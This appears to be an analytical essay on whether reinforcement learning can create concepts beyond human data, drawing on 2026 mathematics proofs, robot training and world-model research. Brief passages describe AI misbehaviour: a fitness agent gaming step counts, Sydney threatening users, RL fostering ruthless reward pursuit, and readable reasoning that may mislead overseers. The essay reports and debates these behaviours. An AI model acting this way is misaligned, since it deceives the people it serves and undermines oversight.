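Meta built a model called CWM partly on this idea. According to *Code World Model* (2026), Meta's researchers mid-trained it on step-by-step records of running Python programs and of agents at work, so that it learned to predict what code does, and then trained it with RL. With extra computation at test time, CWM fixed 65.8% of the software bugs in a standard benchmark, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026). The same survey describes WebWorld, a simulator trained on more than a million recorded sessions on the open web, which can continue a session for over 30 steps.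 An agent could practise in WebWorld much as Dreamer practises in its own world model.

We can't tell from CWM's score how much the prediction training contributed. To measure that, we would need to compare two copies of a model trained with the same RL, only one of which also learned to predict the results of its actions. Hafner and colleagues ran a similar test on DreamerV3 and found that the agent's performance depended more on reconstructing its observations than on predicting reward.

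## What current systems suggest about the ability of future agents

The explanations for why early agents were so narrow can also be used to predict what later agents will be good at. Byrnes, for example, expects language models to do best where they have both human data and checkable rewards. That pattern should last however much companies spend on RL if human data are the only practical source of concepts. But if RL can build concepts too, agents should gradually need less human data, at least for tasks with checkable results.

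| | A program can check the result | No program can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Many human examples** | Proving a theorem, fixing a bug | Planning a wedding, explaining a proof |
| **Few human examples** | Pushing a plug into a tight socket, winning a game that nobody has described | Tidying a stranger's home the way they like it |

People push plugs into sockets every day, but hardly anyone records the forces in their fingers, so a robot has few examples to learn from.

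Every explanation predicts that agents will be better at proving theorems than at tidying a stranger's home, so that comparison doesn't help us choose between them. The plug and the undescribed game are more helpful. Agents should remain much worse at these than at theorems if concepts have to come from human data, but the gap should close if RL can build concepts. If poor rewards are the main obstacle, agents will remain worse at planning weddings than at proving theorems, however many wedding plans they are trained on.

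The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest the gap is closing for games, though the designers built those games from ideas everyone has.

### What the models proved in 2026

Mathematics has an enormous human literature, and it has Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Both Byrnes and the supporters of RL would therefore expect the rapid progress that current systems have made in mathematics.

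In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added results in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography.

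On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these papers fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many candidates, and most of the others are general proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems.

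Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave can focus very sharply for an instant, and the conjecture states that it is far less concentrated at a typical moment. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof by working with the company's model Claude.

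These successes can't show whether RL can do without human concepts, because the models already had many of them. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complains that the models learned to reason by copying what mathematicians had published for free. Wilton also objects that OpenAI has not explained how it chose the problems. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve might be more informative than the successes. If the failures were concentrated in fields with little literature, that would support Byrnes.

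### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

The Erdős result appears to use only concepts that mathematicians already had, so it is not evidence against the view that concepts come mainly from human data. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools in the proof were not new, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks that AI's advantage lies in trying known methods for longer than people do. But the combination of tools was new. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques were used to solve other important problems.

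As a graduate student, Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on quantum parallel repetition, the subject of one of the August results. It concerns how fast two players' chance of success falls when they share entangled particles and have to win many copies of a game at once. OpenAI's proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) suggests that the proof gets further by using techniques that were probably already known in neighbouring fields.

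People sometimes supplied the main idea. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used Anthropic's models to prove that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down. Scientific American reports that they took up an approach by other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and used the models to work through the possibilities.

The October papers also reuse human ideas, sometimes in surprising places. A favourite trick of Roman Sauer's is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. In Proofs and Prompts, Sauer reports finding this trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative.

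The most celebrated of these papers presents a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. They lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had excluded them only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of it, an eighth on each side. One mathematician said a human would get an instant Fields Medal for such work, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). The proof includes a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers left after others are excluded, but Leech and colleagues point out that the proof's stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible.

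The local smoothing proof may contain something newer. People proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. The key to OpenAI's proof for all dimensions is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. When mathematicians talk about having an idea, they often mean inventing an extra object like this that makes a problem tractable. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all of the October papers with clever new ideas that people don't yet understand.

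In July 2026, before most of these results, Byrnes argued that a mathematician who studies an AI-generated proof learns something new only in the sense that one learns a stranger's name. The proof fits into frameworks the mathematician already has or can find in a textbook. A commenter had objected that human discoveries are much the same, each a small insight that rearranges familiar concepts. Byrnes replied that over 200 years such steps took number theory from almost nothing to the Langlands programme, a large set of conjectures linking it to other fields. AlphaZero built up comparable new knowledge of Go through RL, but Byrnes sees no sign that RL on language models does the same.

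The October papers show the start of such accumulation. One of them settles whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The problem was open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in a certain logical form. The model's proof does not need that definition, and it depends on two other new results from the same release. Four of the papers also cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Models are already building on results that no human proved, though this body of work is still far smaller than what two centuries of number theory produced.

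The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis may provide better evidence. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper to explain it. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either. If it is an immensely long application of known methods, Tao's expectation was wrong and Byrnes's view could still be right, but a new type of mathematics would be much harder for Byrnes to explain.

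A cleaner but expensive experiment would be to remove one branch of mathematics, and everything that depends on it, from a model's pretraining data. Developers could then train the model by RL with a proof checker and see whether it reinvents the branch. Without something like this, nobody can easily tell an idea that RL created from one that the model learned from an obscure paper.

The proofs are also a small test of the difference checkable rewards make. Lean confirmed that the Euler proof was correct, but Buckmaster found the models' English explanation of it barely readable. Wilton likewise found that the October papers varied wildly in how well they were written. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and recruits outside experts to organise groups that will make sense of them.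 A lack of human examples can't explain bad explanations of good proofs, because models have had many clearly written textbooks to imitate. The more likely reason is that a program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear. The companies may also have made little effort to make the papers readable.

### Robots, which have fewer examples to learn from

The web contains plenty of text about making coffee, but few records of the movements and forces involved. Robot developers therefore often start with a model pretrained on text and images and train it to imitate people who operate robots by remote control. This produces a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

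In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence added RL to such a model and called the result π*0.6. Its robots practised tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, and people took over by remote control when an attempt was going wrong. A second network learned to predict how many more steps the task would take. If an action brought the robot closer to finishing than the network had predicted, the researchers labelled it as good. They then trained the robot's model on both good and bad actions with their labels, so that they could later prompt it for good ones.

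On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of tasks the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. People supplied the corrections, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the robots learned from the reward. Like most RL on language models, the training made the robots faster and more reliable at things they could already do.

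*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) trained robots in simulation, rewarding them only for completing the whole task, and found something closer to a new behaviour. In the demonstrations for one task, a robot gripped a can, lifted it and set it down next to a pot. After RL, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. On one set of long tasks, the model had learned from a single demonstration of each, and RL raised its success rate from 17% to 92%. But when the starting model never succeeded at a task, RL did not help at all, as the theory of sparse rewards predicts.

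A shortage of human examples matters less when an agent can practise easily. The four-legged robot ANYmal learned to run in a simulator, without examples to imitate. Household work is harder to simulate because cloth, food and clutter behave in complicated ways. Real robots can't practise faster than real time, and someone would have to tidy up between attempts. AlphaZero played 44 million games during nine hours of chess training. A thousand robots taking five minutes per attempt would need about five months of continuous work to make that many attempts.

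Evidence from robots suggests that RL can create motor skills without human data if it has a good simulator, but in an ordinary kitchen it still depends on people to get it started.

### How much more RL could achieve

In October 2025 Ord made the best-known case for expecting little from more RL, using OpenAI's published charts to estimate how quickly its returns diminish. Letting o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, run for 100 times as long on each problem raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while training it with 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. Charts for the next model, o3, fit the same trend.

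Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each of the early GPT models used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that such an increase improves a model about as much as letting it think for 1,000 times as long. Since it takes 100 times as much RL to match a 10-fold increase in thinking time, matching the improvement from one GPT model to the next would take about a million times as much RL.

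By this reasoning, scaling up RL had been cheap only because companies started with so little of it. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds about 9% to the total cost of training. When RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, then slower progress, mainly from letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

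Thirteen months later, a person working with a language model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't refute Ord's curves, because nobody outside the companies knows how much RL their models received, and the most impressive proofs took a lot of thinking time. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. But anyone who read Ord's curves as a forecast of what models could do in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

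The estimate relies heavily on a single mathematics competition and a few models from one company. It is also weak evidence on whether RL is worse value than the alternatives, because pretraining has steeply diminishing returns too. According to one commenter on Byrnes's essay, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute reduces the remaining avoidable error by 11%.

Ord's curves also can't predict improvements in the training method. Another commenter believes that much of what companies call RL already teaches a model more than whether it succeeded or failed. For example, a person can guide a model through a problem it can't solve alone, and developers can then delete the guidance and train the model on what remains. A model can also work on a problem for a long time, write hints for itself, solve the problem again using them, and then train on that solution with the hints removed. Like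 AlphaZero's search, these methods turn extra work into detailed examples. The commenter guesses that the methods could easily multiply RL's contribution by more than ten, but nobody has published a measurement.

Patel, who had also stressed how little information a reward carries, announced shorter AI timelines in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because it advanced so fast in mathematics.

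The first of these forecasts is easier to defend than the second. Like mathematics, much of AI research has a large literature and results that a program can measure, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error. Williams sees a similar resemblance, but also raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Patel's second forecast requires either that AI researchers, human or artificial, find a good way to train models on tasks that no program can check, or that skills from checkable tasks carry over to those tasks. Millidge doubts that they carry over very far, arguing that RL improves performance on the tasks it rewards and has little effect on others, or makes performance on them slightly worse.

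### Learning from experience and from video

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton expect RL to become more important because human data will run out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people know, and may inherit their mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. To find a better theory, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results.

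Sutton and Silver want agents to learn over months or years from a continuous stream of experience. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world instead of from a person who judges whether an answer looks good. For an agent that helps someone get fitter, the rewards might be based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked.

Sutton and Silver's most persuasive example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through RL. This shows how far RL can extend a human starting point when a program can check every result. Heart rates and step counts are much less reliable as feedback than a proof checker, since an agent could raise the step count by advising its user to shake the phone. Sutton and Silver propose that feedback from the user should adjust how the agent combines such measurements.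 That might work, but it brings back the human judgement they hoped to rely on less. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build agents of this kind.

Sutton has also told Patel that language models lack true models of the world, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. This objection applies less to an agent such as Meta's CWM, which learned to predict what happens when a program runs.

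LeCun agrees that text is the wrong foundation, but wants to replace it mainly with observation. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly 2 megabytes per second from the eyes, this comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the text used to train a large language model. Much of this data is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much a child learns from it. Still, a system that could learn from seeing would have a very large amount of data available.

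V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is the clearest demonstration of what this approach can do. The model first learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting compressed descriptions of hidden parts instead of their pixels, so it could ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. The researchers then trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could also predict the effects of a robot's movements. The robot receives a picture of the goal and searches for movements that the model predicts will bring it closer.

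In two laboratories where V-JEPA 2 had no training data, it controlled robot arms that picked up objects and placed them correctly in 65% to 80% of attempts. The robots had no rewards and no practice at the task, though they did need pictures of the intermediate steps, and planning each movement took 16 seconds. This is better evidence for the value of concepts than most results with imitation, because V-JEPA 2 has no policy that could have copied people's habits. It learned to predict the effects of movements, and a search used those predictions to choose which movements to make. However, the tasks were very simple, and the robots' ability to plan depended on how well a picture can describe a goal. A picture can show a tidy room, but a picture of a valid train ticket would do little to help an agent buy one. LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models of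 this kind.

Both programmes will eventually face the problem of exploration, which Millidge considers far from solved. RL on language models has mostly avoided it by relying on pretraining and mid-training. Millidge describes the industry's plan as collecting human data for every economically valuable task, giving models enough examples of people exploring that they learn to explore in general, or both.

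Collecting examples can't help with tasks that no person knows how to do, the tasks that most interest Sutton and Silver. The second option looks more promising after the results on ARC-AGI-3, but the games in that benchmark respond instantly and let a player undo mistakes. A scientist deciding which experiment to run may wait months for one result and has no list of available actions.

### Whether agents will stay close to human behaviour

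The source of an agent's abilities may also affect its behaviour. Byrnes argues that a model that learns by imitation will behave more or less like the people in its data, faults and decency included, whereas RL reinforces whatever earns reward and so tends to produce ruthless pursuit of it. Sydney, the Bing chatbot of 2023, became notorious for threatening and pleading with its users. Byrnes believes it was the product of imitation alone, and considers its bad behaviour recognisably human, unlike the single-minded pursuit of goals in some later models. Byrnes observes that models still reason in mostly readable language, although RL does nothing to keep it readable, and takes this as a sign that imitation still shapes them more than RL does. If so, more RL should weaken the human influence. Byrnes is worried that the relatively small amount used so far has already caused obvious problems.

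Several readers doubted that imitation offers this much protection. Human writing includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about alien minds, and RL could combine and amplify such material into something unlike any person. If goals, like general methods of reasoning, take little information to specify, RL could change them completely while leaving nearly all of a model's knowledge unchanged. Another reader pointed out that readable reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, much as a mathematician's notes can use ordinary words for new ideas. Byrnes accepts that a model could use some new concepts while its reasoning stays readable, and claims only that RL can't have totally transformed the model.
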